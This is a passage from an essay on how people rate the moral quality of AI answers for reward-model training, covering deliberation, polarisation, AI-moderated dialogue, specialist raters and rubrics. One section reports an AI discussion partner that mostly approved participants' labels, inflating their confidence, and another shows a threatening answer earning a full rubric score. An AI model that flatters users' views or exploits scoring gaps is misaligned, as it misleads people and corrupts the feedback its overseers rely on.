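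### Agreement where there is no answer key

The other task in that experiment was to decide whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Schaekermann and colleagues chose 40 short reviews on which earlier workers had split three to two. Sarcasm has no official definition, so they couldn't score accuracy. They could only measure whether a case was resolved, meaning that every member of the group privately chose the same label at the end.

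Clear rules did not appear to make disputes easier to settle. The odds of resolving a dispute were somewhat higher for sarcasm than for the task with rules, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Similarly, Khadar and colleagues found that after the discussion stages, workers had changed 11.4% of their sarcasm labels, compared with 7.6% of their labels about people and places. People can evidently persuade one another whether or not a question has a right answer, so a high resolution rate is not evidence that raters found the right answer.

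Disputes were harder to settle when members thought that the case was subjective, the definition vague or the evidence contradictory. The odds of reaching agreement were about half as high in groups split two against one as in groups that a dropout had left split one against one. Schaekermann and colleagues also tested for groupthink by counting how often groups of three settled on the original majority's label. The groups did so about half the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that the lone dissenter won over, so the result could have been the same even if the majority had won nearly all the disputes that ended in agreement.

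Political scientists have a measure that doesn't require a right answer or a consensus. As Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, explains, people can disagree about what to do while sharing an understanding of why they disagree, which deliberation theorists call meta-consensus. The Deliberative Reason Index estimates this. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations and rank several options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate (c) and how closely their rankings correlate (r). Then

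index = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − r| over all pairs)

Suppose two raters give similar weight to the considerations in the phone case (c = 0.8) but rank the possible answers quite differently (r = −0.2). Their index is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which suggests a problem, because people who agree about the reasons should mostly agree about the answers. In discussion, they discover that one of them took "trust" to mean trusting the partner and the other took it to mean trusting one's gut. Their ratings now diverge (c = 0.3), and their rankings are a little closer (r = 0.2). They still disagree, but they can now see why, and the index rises to 0.8.

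This is a better measure of discussion than the resolution rate, and researchers have validated it on nineteen citizens' assemblies. It would need adapting for raters because it requires a ranking of several options, and most comparisons have only two. It also can't detect a consideration that nobody raises. If every rater ignores the partner and rates warmth highest, their ratings and rankings will match perfectly and get the top score of 1. A company would still need planted flaws or matched pairs to find out whether the raters had missed something.

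### Which disagreements deserve a discussion?

Since discussion is expensive, it makes sense to use it only when raters actually disagree, and sometimes their answers differ without conflicting. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators per language described what potentially toxic Reddit comments implied, including whom each comment was about and whether it attributed a bad quality, bad behaviour or a bad situation to them. One comment discussed the Turkish earthquakes, the idea that God was punishing the country, and President Erdoğan's turn away from secularism. One annotator recorded that Muslim Turks had suffered harm, another that Erdoğan behaved badly, and the third that his government did, and all three descriptions fit the comment.

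The three English annotators reviewed 47 comments and classified their disagreements. Depending on the question, all three had initially given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments. After they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Their complete descriptions initially matched for 4% of comments, and for 43% after the same adjustments. For about another third of comments, they accepted that their readings were different but defensible.

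These figures probably make the disagreements look a little too benign. The people who had disagreed also decided whether the disagreement was real, and they could see one another's answers. They looked only at comments where they already agreed on basic matters such as whether the comment might be toxic. Agreement on that question across the English comments was fairly low, with a kappa of 0.35. Still, a rating form could easily create the same kind of false dispute. If it asks for the main flaw in the warm answer, one rater may write "ignores consent" and another "encourages sneaking around", even though they don't actually disagree.

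Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate individual uncertainty from differences between people, and treat them differently. Instead of giving an item one score, each rater marks the range of scores that she would accept. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two measures are roughly:

ambiguity = average width of the ranges

disagreement = (overlap expected by chance) − (actual overlap)

Disagreement here is ambiguity (the width of the raters' ranges) minus overlap (the share of one rater's range that falls inside another's). Wide ranges overlap more by chance. Suppose two raters both score the warm answer's harmfulness as "anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8". Both are unsure, so ambiguity is 0.6, but their ranges overlap completely, so disagreement is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If one instead says 0.1 to 0.3 and the other says 0.7 to 0.9, each is more certain, so ambiguity is only 0.2, but their ranges don't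 overlap, so disagreement is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2.

Ambiguous items get more context. Disputed items go to a small group that discusses the case and writes a guideline to prevent similar disputes. In the phone case, a line about whether the couple share passcodes would help the first pair of raters, while the second pair would have a disagreement to discuss.

Chen and Zhang tested two remedies on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which workers rated for toxicity. Showing workers the earlier comment to which each one replied reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. Guidelines from the raters' discussions reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the most disputed tenth. Each tenth is only five comments, picked for their extreme scores, so new raters would probably have given somewhat less extreme scores anyway. The other remedy made no significant difference in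 either case, which is partly reassuring because new raters alone should have produced a similar drop under both remedies.

The guidelines had no significant effect when applied to all 50 comments, and on average both ambiguity and disagreement rose slightly. Chen and Zhang then simulated applying each remedy only to the comments that seemed to need it. Ambiguity and disagreement both fell on average, but neither drop was statistically significant. Part of the problem was that the guidelines were narrow or vague. For example, one stated that criticism of policies rather than people isn't toxic, which does little to help raters judge a comment about a person.

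A more basic limitation is that opposite guidelines can score equally well on this measure. The discussion groups' instructions for writing guidelines stated that there was no single correct answer and that a guideline only had to settle what to do. In the example, about comparing the sizes of round objects, two opposite guidelines were equally acceptable. That is fine for round objects, but "privacy comes first" and "a suspicious partner may look" would also score equally well, because each would settle the phone question.

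### Groups judging moral questions

When groups discuss moral questions, their verdicts often shift in a predictable direction. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) asked mock jurors to decide, first alone and then as a group, how harshly to punish companies that had injured someone. Juries whose members initially favoured harsh punishment tended to be harsher than their typical member, while those whose members favoured mild punishment tended to be milder. Discussion mostly raised the amount of money awarded.

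Psychologists call this group polarisation and usually explain it in two ways. A group that leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and members may want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. If four out of five raters slightly prefer the warm answer, the discussion will probably produce several reasons why a worried man deserves the truth, and perhaps one mention of his partner. On the *HelpSteer2-Preference* scale, four scores of −1 could become four scores of −3. The reward model would then learn the same preference more strongly, even though nobody had found a better reason for it.

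Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) used something close to the four-step procedure. Groups of four or five people judged moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. The joint verdicts were more utilitarian than the verdicts members gave privately, either before or after the discussion. A company that recorded only the joint verdicts would therefore have data that didn't match what its raters thought once they were alone again. The researchers also found that people felt less anxious during and after the discussion, and they suggest that being in a group makes it easier to approve of breaking a moral rule. If so, better arguments may not explain why the groups' verdicts were more utilitarian.

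Navajas and colleagues (2019) studied when groups reach a compromise. At live events, thousands of people rated how acceptable controversial actions were, then tried in groups of three to agree on a rating. The groups that succeeded often had one confident member with a moderate view and others who held extreme views less confidently. The confident moderates had the most influence on the group's rating.

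Whether that is good depends on why they were confident. A moderate may have considered both sides of the phone question carefully, or may just prefer compromise. None of these three experiments had an independent standard for the verdicts, so they can show which way discussion moves people but not whether their answers improve. No one seems to have tried the full procedure on the moral quality of AI responses and then checked the private votes against planted flaws or matched pairs.

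### An AI as the other side

Live discussions are hard to organise. Schaekermann and colleagues had to exclude 26% of their groups because people dropped out. Khadar and colleagues replaced the other workers with an AI model, Claude 3 Haiku, which they told to ask Socratic questions and not to give its own opinions. They had 133 people label one product review for sarcasm and one sentence about a person and a place, discuss each label with the AI, and then label both again.

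On the sentences with an answer key, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, a much larger gain than in the data from human groups. However, the comparison isn't randomised. The two sets of workers came from different websites, years apart, and Khadar and colleagues' participants had only two items to think about.

The labels make the gain harder to interpret. Of the 71 labels, the number that were correct rose from 38 to 46, but nearly all the improvement came from people who switched from saying that the sentence expressed the relation to saying that it didn't. Someone who always answered "not expressed" would have got 45 right. In a few conversations, the AI had also wrongly told people that the sentence must state the relation outright, which would push them towards answering "not expressed".

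| | Before the dialogue | After the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Said "expressed" when that was right | 18 of 26 (69%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| Said "expressed" when that was wrong | 25 of 45 (56%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The wrong answers fell much more than the right ones, so people seem to have become better at telling the cases apart as well as more sceptical. If the AI had only made them more sceptical, both rows should have fallen by a similar proportion. With so few labels, this conclusion is tentative, but the comparison shows why accuracy alone can mislead when most of the cases have the same answer.

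Participants' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Across both tasks, they were "very sure" of 57.5% of their labels before the dialogue and 85.3% afterwards. In its most common type of message, the AI approved the participant's label. One participant called it "an echo chamber", and another said it was easy to "steam roll". In a different conversation, the AI told the participant which label was more accurate. A rater who defended the warm answer to a partner like this might keep the same verdict and become much more certain of it.

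The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* describes two larger experiments, with 5,000 participants in all, in which an AI asked people to set out the arguments for their political positions. In the first, this moderated extreme views on gun restrictions related to mental health, compared with writing down one's reflections or using an AI that only managed emotions or corrected grammar. In the second, people with extreme views on abortion, handguns or voter identification who did this also became more moderate than those who got help only with grammar. They gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion, and only some of it remained after a month.

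The comparison with reflective writing suggests that the dialogue did more than give people time to think. The transcripts showed people considering other perspectives more, which is what a rater who has forgotten the partner needs to do, but they didn't show better arguments. The effect was concentrated among people who were unsure to begin with, had little contact with the other party and tended to follow political leaders. Perhaps the dialogue helped them notice that they had taken their opinions from others, or perhaps people who are easily led by politicians are easily led by an AI too.

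Moderation is an improvement only if the extreme view was wrong. In 1800, a person who wanted to abolish slavery immediately held an extreme view in most places, and talking her into gradual reform would not have improved her judgement. Suppose dialogue moves one rater from −3 to −1 on the phone question and another from +3 to +1. If the question has a right answer, one of them has probably moved away from it, and the reward model receives a weaker signal from both.

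A fairer test would include some pairs that clearly justify a strong verdict, such as one where an answer encourages the user to threaten his partner. Raters who have learned to consider other perspectives should keep their extreme ratings on those pairs and change their ratings only where they had overlooked something. If the dialogue moves every verdict towards the middle, it is teaching raters to be moderate regardless of the case.

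### Statements that everyone can accept

AI can also write the group's conclusion. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants privately write down their opinions on a political question. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. Participants criticise that statement and the system revises it. Participants generally preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators. The policy paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes the aim as a statement of common ground that participants will approve. In a related Stanford design, *Beyond Moderation*, people vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds of discussion.

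If five raters used such a system for the phone question, a statement like "trust matters in any relationship, and he should think carefully before doing anything he might regret" could win everyone's approval without settling whether he may read the messages. Tessler and colleagues did find that successful statements incorporated dissenting views as well as the majority's. But selecting for approval favours vague statements wherever the raters disagree, and those are the cases the company wanted help with.

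According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, finding a consensus without human interaction isn't deliberation, because deliberation also requires exploring conflicting ideas. This matters most if raters hold authority in Coyne's sense, since the process is then part of what makes their decision legitimate. A company that treats ratings as evidence can worry less about whether the process counts as deliberation, as long as the raters notice what they had missed.

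Flechtner's objection applies in both cases. A group can agree on a conclusion without sharing any reasoning, so participants' approval of a statement doesn't show that they understand one another. He also doubts that current AI models can reliably integrate different perspectives on their own. In 1,980 simulated discussions on citizens'-assembly topics, groups of five AI agents argued as politely and thoroughly as people do. But they started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, and their Deliberative Reason Index rose only slightly, mostly on practical questions rather than ethical ones. Replacing human raters with a panel of AI agents would therefore risk losing the main benefit of discussion, which is that another rater may have thought of someone the rest overlooked, such as the partner.

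Flechtner is more comfortable with AI as a tool for human reasoning. For the phone question, a system could collect the raters' reasons without combining them into a verdict, and show a point that only one person raised as prominently as one that four people raised. The raters could then read the list and vote privately.

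## Are specialists better moral judges than crowdworkers?

Discussion can only spread what somebody in the group already knows. If no rater knows what tends to happen after one partner searches the other's phone, they won't find out by talking for an hour. Companies hire specialists to fill such gaps. But people specialise in different things, so evidence that ethicists judge well would give us little reason to think psychiatrists do.

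### What a specialist might know

A rater trained in ethics has practice analyzing arguments and drawing distinctions. On the phone question, she might separate what the partner has agreed to from what the partner would only put up with, or ask whether the user would accept the same treatment himself, but she may know nothing about couples.

Professionals know the facts and duties of their field. A counsellor, for example, has seen what happens when people find out that a partner has been reading their messages. A psychiatrist should know which signs suggest that someone is in danger, and when an exception to confidentiality applies.

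Lived experience is knowledge of a harm gained by suffering it. A woman whose former partner went through her phone every night may see a danger in the advice "trust your gut" that other raters miss. But another woman may have discovered a long affair only by looking at her partner's phone, and be glad she did. Both women were wronged, and a company that recruited only raters like one of them would get a lopsided pool.

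How people acquired their knowledge also matters. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it deserves trust only where situations are fairly regular and people find out about their mistakes. A counsellor gets some of this feedback, but late and only from couples who return. An ethicist who gets the phone question wrong may hear objections from colleagues, but no event will show that she was mistaken.

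### Can anyone recognise a moral expert?

In "Moral Experts" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have a special competence to say what people ought to do, contrary to a view then common among his colleagues. He thought that reaching a sound moral conclusion takes information, a grasp of moral concepts, an ability to spot bad arguments, and time. Someone trained in these skills and paid to think about moral questions should therefore get them right more often than someone who isn't, even without being a nicer person or having a special moral sense.

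In 2007, Michael Cholbi described what he called the credentials problem. Someone who knows no medicine can still see whether a doctor's patients recover. Moral advice has no equally visible result, so only people who don't need a moral expert can tell whether the expert's advice is good. A company choosing raters has the same problem. It could score applicants if it already knew which answers were morally better, but then it would have much less reason to hire them.

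Cholbi also thought that a real moral expert must be motivated to follow her own advice. Ethicists do poorly on that test, since Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behave about as well as other professors. This seems less of a worry for rating AI answers. A rater who reads her husband's messages could still notice that the warm answer never mentions the partner.

The best reply to Cholbi is that a company can check some of the skills Singer listed without knowing the right verdict. It can test whether an applicant notices a false premise, knows the standard objections to her own view, or treats matching cases alike. There is some evidence that philosophers have such skills. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) cites a study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments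 and evidence much better than groups that included schoolteachers. It also cites a study in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

These checks can screen out careless applicants, but an applicant can pass them without being wise. Aristotle defended slavery even though he could evaluate arguments better than almost anyone.

Philosophers have a more ambitious version of the reply, known as the expertise defence. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that it often relies on a comparison with mathematics and physics. Laypeople's mistakes about physics don't count against physicists' judgements, so laypeople's unreliable moral intuitions shouldn't count against those of philosophers. This version is useful because researchers can test it. If training makes moral intuitions more reliable, irrelevant details should influence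 philosophers less than other people.

### Changing the order of the cases

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this by showing professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair contrasted snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. Another contrasted identical conduct, such as drunk driving, that killed someone in one case and harmed nobody in the other, and the study also used trolley cases. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the comparison groups.

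The 2015 experiment gave philosophers a better chance to do well. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two trolley cases. In one, someone diverts a boxcar onto a side track. In the other, someone pushes a man into a boxcar's path or drops him through a trapdoor. A random half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to think about how they would respond to other versions of the case.

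On a scale from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated the diversion 3.2 on average when they saw it first, which is slightly good, and 4.2 when they saw it second, which is slightly bad. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. The effect was smaller for the trapdoor (0.31) and the push (0.18).

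Participants also chose between two programmes for dealing with a disaster. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. The safe programme saves 200 for certain, and the gamble has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", but both versions described the same outcomes.

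| Group | What differed | Result in one version | Result in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Wording: "saved" or "die" | 32% chose the gamble | 79% chose the gamble |
| Other graduates | Wording: "saved" or "die" | 43% chose the gamble | 83% chose the gamble |
| Ethics specialists | Order: diversion first or second | 26% rated the two boxcar cases the same | 56% rated them the same |
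| Other philosophers | Order: diversion first or second | 42% rated the two boxcar cases the same | 52% rated them the same |

The ethics specialists look worse than their colleagues, but the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of philosophical expertise that protected people from these effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these specific problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no more resistant. The instruction to reflect didn't help either, although it roughly doubled the time people took.

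Unlike measures of agreement, this experiment tests discernment, and it doesn't require the experimenters to decide whether diverting the boxcar is right. Suppose every philosopher who saw the diversion first approved of it, and every philosopher who saw it second condemned it. Agreement within each group would be perfect, but the philosophers would have failed the test, because the order of two stories has no bearing on whether an act is right. They would have passed if each group had split evenly between approving and condemning it.

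The effect of order on the philosophers' trolley verdicts is hard to defend as learning. Seeing a man pushed to his death might teach a layperson something relevant about the diversion, but 77% of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems and the principle they are used to test, so they should have had little left to learn. Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue against a similar defence of the disaster verdicts, that people who read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" have a reason to prefer the safe programme under that wording. If that were the explanation, the wording should have had the same effect on the second scenario each person saw, but answers to that scenario were much closer to an even split.

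The earlier experiment also suggested that order can influence philosophers' principles. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* found that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other, a result Schwitzgebel discussed in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). In these experiments, the doctrine was that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. The difference did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%. However, philosophers who had judged the push were less likely than those who had judged the trapdoor to say that harming someone face to face is morally *better* than harming them impersonally (22% against 32%). Other graduates showed no clear shift. Perhaps philosophers are quicker than other graduates to adjust a principle to fit the verdict they have just given.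 If so, a specialist's written rationale could look consistent without showing that the verdict was sound.

Later work is slightly more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that draws it towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' answers didn't clearly depend on this. But the "saved" and "die" wording of the disease problem still affected the philosophers, and across all five tests their advantage over laypeople was not statistically significant. Even the effect of the shark wording on laypeople would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

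Horvath and Wiegmann also found no sign of a bias that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported in philosophers, who seemed to judge an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. So philosophers don't show every bias that researchers have proposed, but it is hard to predict which ones they will resist.

Shuffling the queue separately for each rater is a cheaper way to deal with order effects than hiring philosophers. The warm answer will then follow a shocking answer for some raters and a bland one for others, so the distortions will partly cancel out. Wording effects are harder to fix, because every rater usually reads the same question. Philosophers may still be useful for other reasons, such as noticing someone whom an answer leaves out. These experiments didn't test that, because they used very short stories that stated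 every relevant fact.

### Psychiatrists rating AI answers

The evidence about clinicians is more direct, because some have rated the kind of text that companies train on. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and discussing practice cases. They then separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

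The raters agreed poorly with one another. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers conventionally regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer set out the AI's limits. Psychiatrist C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored as 4. C later explained in an interview that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

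The interviews also suggested broader differences. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold answer might lead a person to close the chat and never ask for help again. C emphasised that advice suited to one culture could be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but legitimate clinical philosophies, so an average of their scores represents nobody's view. On boundaries, for example, C's 2 and A's 4 average to 3, which neither thought was right.

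This explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on reasons people gave after the fact, and the researchers read the interviews to explain the numbers. C's rule at least fits C's scores. To test the explanation properly, researchers could add "I'm an AI, not a professional" to an answer, change nothing else, and see whether C's score rises while A's stays the same.

The dispute over boundaries is less clearly about psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the psychiatrists' views on whether people should use AI for mental health support probably affected their ratings. Medical training doesn't settle how often a chatbot should remind people that it is an AI. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement, the company could decide that itself and tell them.

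The figures may also exaggerate how much the psychiatrists would disagree in ordinary preference training, where raters compare answers. Suppose A scores the warm answer 3 and the plain answer 5, while C scores them 1 and 3. Their scores differ, but both prefer the plain answer. C did score more strictly on several qualities, and a constant gap like this matters much less when raters only pick the better answer. Such a gap can also explain the negative reliability figure (−0.203) that Jafari and colleagues report for boundaries. They take it to mean that some raters scored high where others scored low, but a strict rater and a lenient one can produce a negative figure even if they never rank two answers differently.

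C's average scores for harm were above 4.7. The study concludes from this that C thought the answers were the most harmful as well as the least therapeutic, but it also says that 5 was the best score on every scale, which would mean that C thought the answers were almost harmless. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about answers that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points) than about suicidal ideation (0.598), although the study's summary claims that they disagreed most about suicide. The differences between topics were fairly small, with the lowest average deviation being 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

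Clinicians can agree much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a scheme called VERA-MH to rate how chatbots dealt with suicide risk, and their reliability was about 0.77. The scheme includes a category for AI boundaries, but the serious failures recorded there were concrete, such as giving information about suicide methods or diagnosing the user. Clinicians can probably agree more easily on whether a chatbot has named a method than on how modest it should sound. The two studies also used different raters, chatbots and procedures, so the form of the question may explain only part of the gap.

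Specialists in a single study can also agree more about some qualities than others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated supportive conversations, and their median agreement was 0.53 for empathy but only 0.28 for fluency. Having specialists score different qualities separately may therefore help. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026) had two experts with psychiatric training rate AI replies on six attributes, some for the quality of the guidance and others for emotional tone. With separate scores, a counsellor could give the warm answer high marks for tone and low marks for advice, a distinction that a single preference would hide.

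None of this shows whether clinicians judge better than crowdworkers. Finding out would take an experiment in which both groups rate the same answers, some with planted flaws, and nobody seems to have published one. A clinical qualification can't replace such a test, even on factual questions. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only marginally better than chance.

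### Expert labels and amateur labels

Research on labelling offers more comparisons between experts and amateurs, but "expert" often means something other than a good moral judge. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, studied German texts that use moral values to support a demand, such as a call to stop eating meat because it makes animals suffer. Three experts and two student assistants with a few months' experience on the project decided whether each of 150 passages did this. The experts agreed with one another more than any other group did.

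The experts were the project's leader and two doctoral researchers who had worked on it for over a year. They knew the project's definition of moralising well, and it was broader than the everyday one. They labelled 38% of the passages as moralising, compared with 23–24% for the students. Becker and colleagues also trained annotators to analyse the language, not to judge whether the moral claims were right. So the result shows that people who share a definition apply it more consistently. The politeness guideline would also make raters more consistent, but it made their verdicts worse.

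Experience doesn't always produce agreement. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) had ten experienced annotators rate the toxicity of 50 online comments. The six who had done subjective labelling for at least five years agreed less (0.269, on a scale similar to kappa) than the four who had done it for one year (0.400). With so few people, one unusual annotator could account for the difference. The more experienced group may also have become more confident in their own readings, which might make them either better or worse judges.

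In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) compared crowdworkers with feminist and anti-racist activists, chosen because their knowledge bears more directly on the harm. Both groups labelled tweets for racism and sexism. The crowdworkers called more tweets hateful, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. The activists could probably tell when a tweet was harmless despite containing an offensive word. But a classifier can also perform well because its training labels are consistent, whether or not they are right.

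Other researchers treat expert labels as the correct answers. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), 109 crowdworkers labelled tweets for misogyny. Their accuracy, measured as agreement with experts, varied with their politics, personality, moral integrity and sexist attitudes. The experts' label is a reasonable standard when a crowdworker with sexist views misses an obvious insult, but on a borderline joke, accuracy might partly measure whether the crowdworker shares the experts' politics.

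### Lived experience

People in a group that a comment attacks may notice things that others miss. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters found online comments more toxic than a control group did. But people in the same group don't necessarily agree with each other. In Dutta and colleagues' reanalysis, agreement about toxicity was low in all three groups, at 0.240 in the control group, 0.268 among LGBTQ raters and 0.202 among African American raters.

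They also compared agreement between groups with agreement inside them, using a ratio that works out as

normalised agreement = (agreement between groups) / √(agreement in group 1 × agreement in group 2)

A value of 1 means people agree with the other group as much as with their own. Agreement between the control group and the LGBTQ raters was 0.207, so the ratio is 0.207 / √(0.240 × 0.268), or about 0.82. Group membership made some difference, but most of the disagreement was within each group, so a company that hires one gay rater to represent gay people will mostly learn that rater's own views.

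Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, recruited a much broader pool of 637 people, balanced across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images. In optional comments, many drew on their own experience or raised concerns that the form's categories didn't cover, such as fear at a picture of a child hanging from a roof. A third of the raters left no comments, so the comments don't represent all participants equally. The raters weren't specialists, and the study doesn't show that their verdicts were better than those of a narrower group.

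Its form did have one feature that would suit the phone question. Raters scored separately how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it, and they consistently gave higher scores for others. A rater who had to score the warm answer's harm to the user and to his partner would at least have to think about the partner. The score for her would still be a guess, and someone who had been in her position might guess better.

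Some of what people learn from experience can be written down. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, describes a project to label language that demeans autistic people. One sentence in the data looks harmless on its own, but the surrounding sentences show that it refers to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. A rater needs to see those sentences and know the history of the claim. The project gave its annotators a glossary and an introduction to anti-autistic prejudice. A glossary can explain why a phrase is insulting, but it probably can't convey everything an autistic person would notice.

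### Specialists as advisers

The main objection to replacing crowdworkers with specialists is that it narrows whose values count. Professionals tend to have more education and higher incomes than the people they advise, and they have often learned the same ideas in the same courses. Only a third of the participants in the 2015 experiment on philosophers and other graduates were women. If counsellors value openness above privacy, they might judge the phone question differently from the public, and hiring more of them would only repeat that preference. If raters are meant to decide how the system behaves, specialists have no claim to more votes than anyone else.

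The objection is strongest when specialists decide the verdict, but they can instead supply information and leave the verdict to others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took a similar approach to evaluating answers to people with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, and raters who were not clinicians applied them with substantial agreement. This agreement doesn't show that they applied the criteria as a psychiatrist would, and the researchers plan to use specialist raters in future.

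A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why advice might be a good use of a specialist's time. Suppose the better answer to the phone question depends on what usually happens to couples after a secret search. A counsellor picks the better answer 90% of the time. Each crowdworker picks it only 40% of the time, because most assume that a quick look will settle the matter. A majority of five crowdworkers is right about 32% of the time. If the counsellor writes two sentences about what usually happens, and crowdworkers who read them are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, slightly better than the counsellor alone.

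The calculation assumes that the crowdworkers still err independently, but they have all read the same note. If the counsellor is mistaken about couples, she may mislead all five. She could also present a moral judgement as a fact. Research could support or refute the claim that "people who search a partner's phone often go on checking it", but "searching a partner's phone is a betrayal" is a moral judgement that raters may accept simply because a counsellor wrote it. A company could reduce these risks by asking specialists to write only about likely consequences, professional duties and the meaning of particular phrases, and by including notes from people with different experiences of the harm.

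The company could check whether raters are learning from a note or deferring to its author by repeating the test with good and bad arguments, and putting a counsellor's name on half of the notes of each kind. If the signed notes change raters' judgements equally whether the arguments are good or bad, raters are deferring to the counsellor's credentials, and their ratings reflect her judgement instead of their own.

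## Do rubrics sharpen moral judgement or replace it?

A counsellor's note gives raters information, but they still decide how much it matters. With a rubric, its author decides in advance which features of an answer count and how much each is worth, and the rater only reports which ones are present.

### Turning a verdict into a score

Suppose a company stops asking raters to pick the better answer to the phone question and instead gives them five weighted criteria. The criteria with positive weights describe things a good answer should do, and the one with a negative weight describes something it shouldn't.

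| Criterion | Weight | Warm answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's worry | +1 | Yes | No |
| Points out that his partner hasn't agreed to a search | +3 | No | Yes |
| Explains what could happen if she found out | +2 | No | No |
| Suggests another way to deal with his suspicion | +2 | No | Yes |
| Encourages him to read her messages without her consent | −3 | Yes | No |

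One common way to combine these is

score = 100 × (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / (total weight, ignoring signs)

The total weight is 11. The plain answer gets (3 + 2 + 3) / 11, or 73 points, and the warm answer gets 1 / 11, or 9 points. "I can't help with that" would get 27 points, three times as much as the warm answer, because it doesn't encourage the search. Raters could disagree about whether refusing to discuss the problem deserves any credit, but whoever chose the formula has already decided this for all of them.

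Ann, Ben and Carla all chose the warm answer earlier. Ann, who skimmed, would probably benefit most from this form, because it makes her look for the point about consent. The second criterion would also correct Ben's assumption about shared passcodes. Carla, who thinks the user is entitled to look, would tick the same boxes as everyone else, so the data would not show her view. The company loses nothing by this if it only wants raters to extend its designers' judgement, but if it wants to know what people believe, it would miss a real disagreement.

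### A full score for a bad answer

A third answer might sympathise with the user, point out that his partner hasn't agreed to a search, warn that she may never trust him again if she finds out, and tell him not to look. It might then suggest that he threaten to move out with the children unless she stops seeing her friends without him.

This answer scores 100 because it has all four good features and lacks the bad one, but it recommends controlling her through a threat. The company could add a criterion about threats, but the next answer might suggest telling her that a friend saw her with another man, to see how she reacts. Gaps like these matter more in training than in a one-off test, because training also rewards answers that score well for bad reasons.

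An easy safeguard is to ask raters for an overall verdict before showing them the criteria. The company could then find what its rubric leaves out by looking at answers that score well but that raters dislike.

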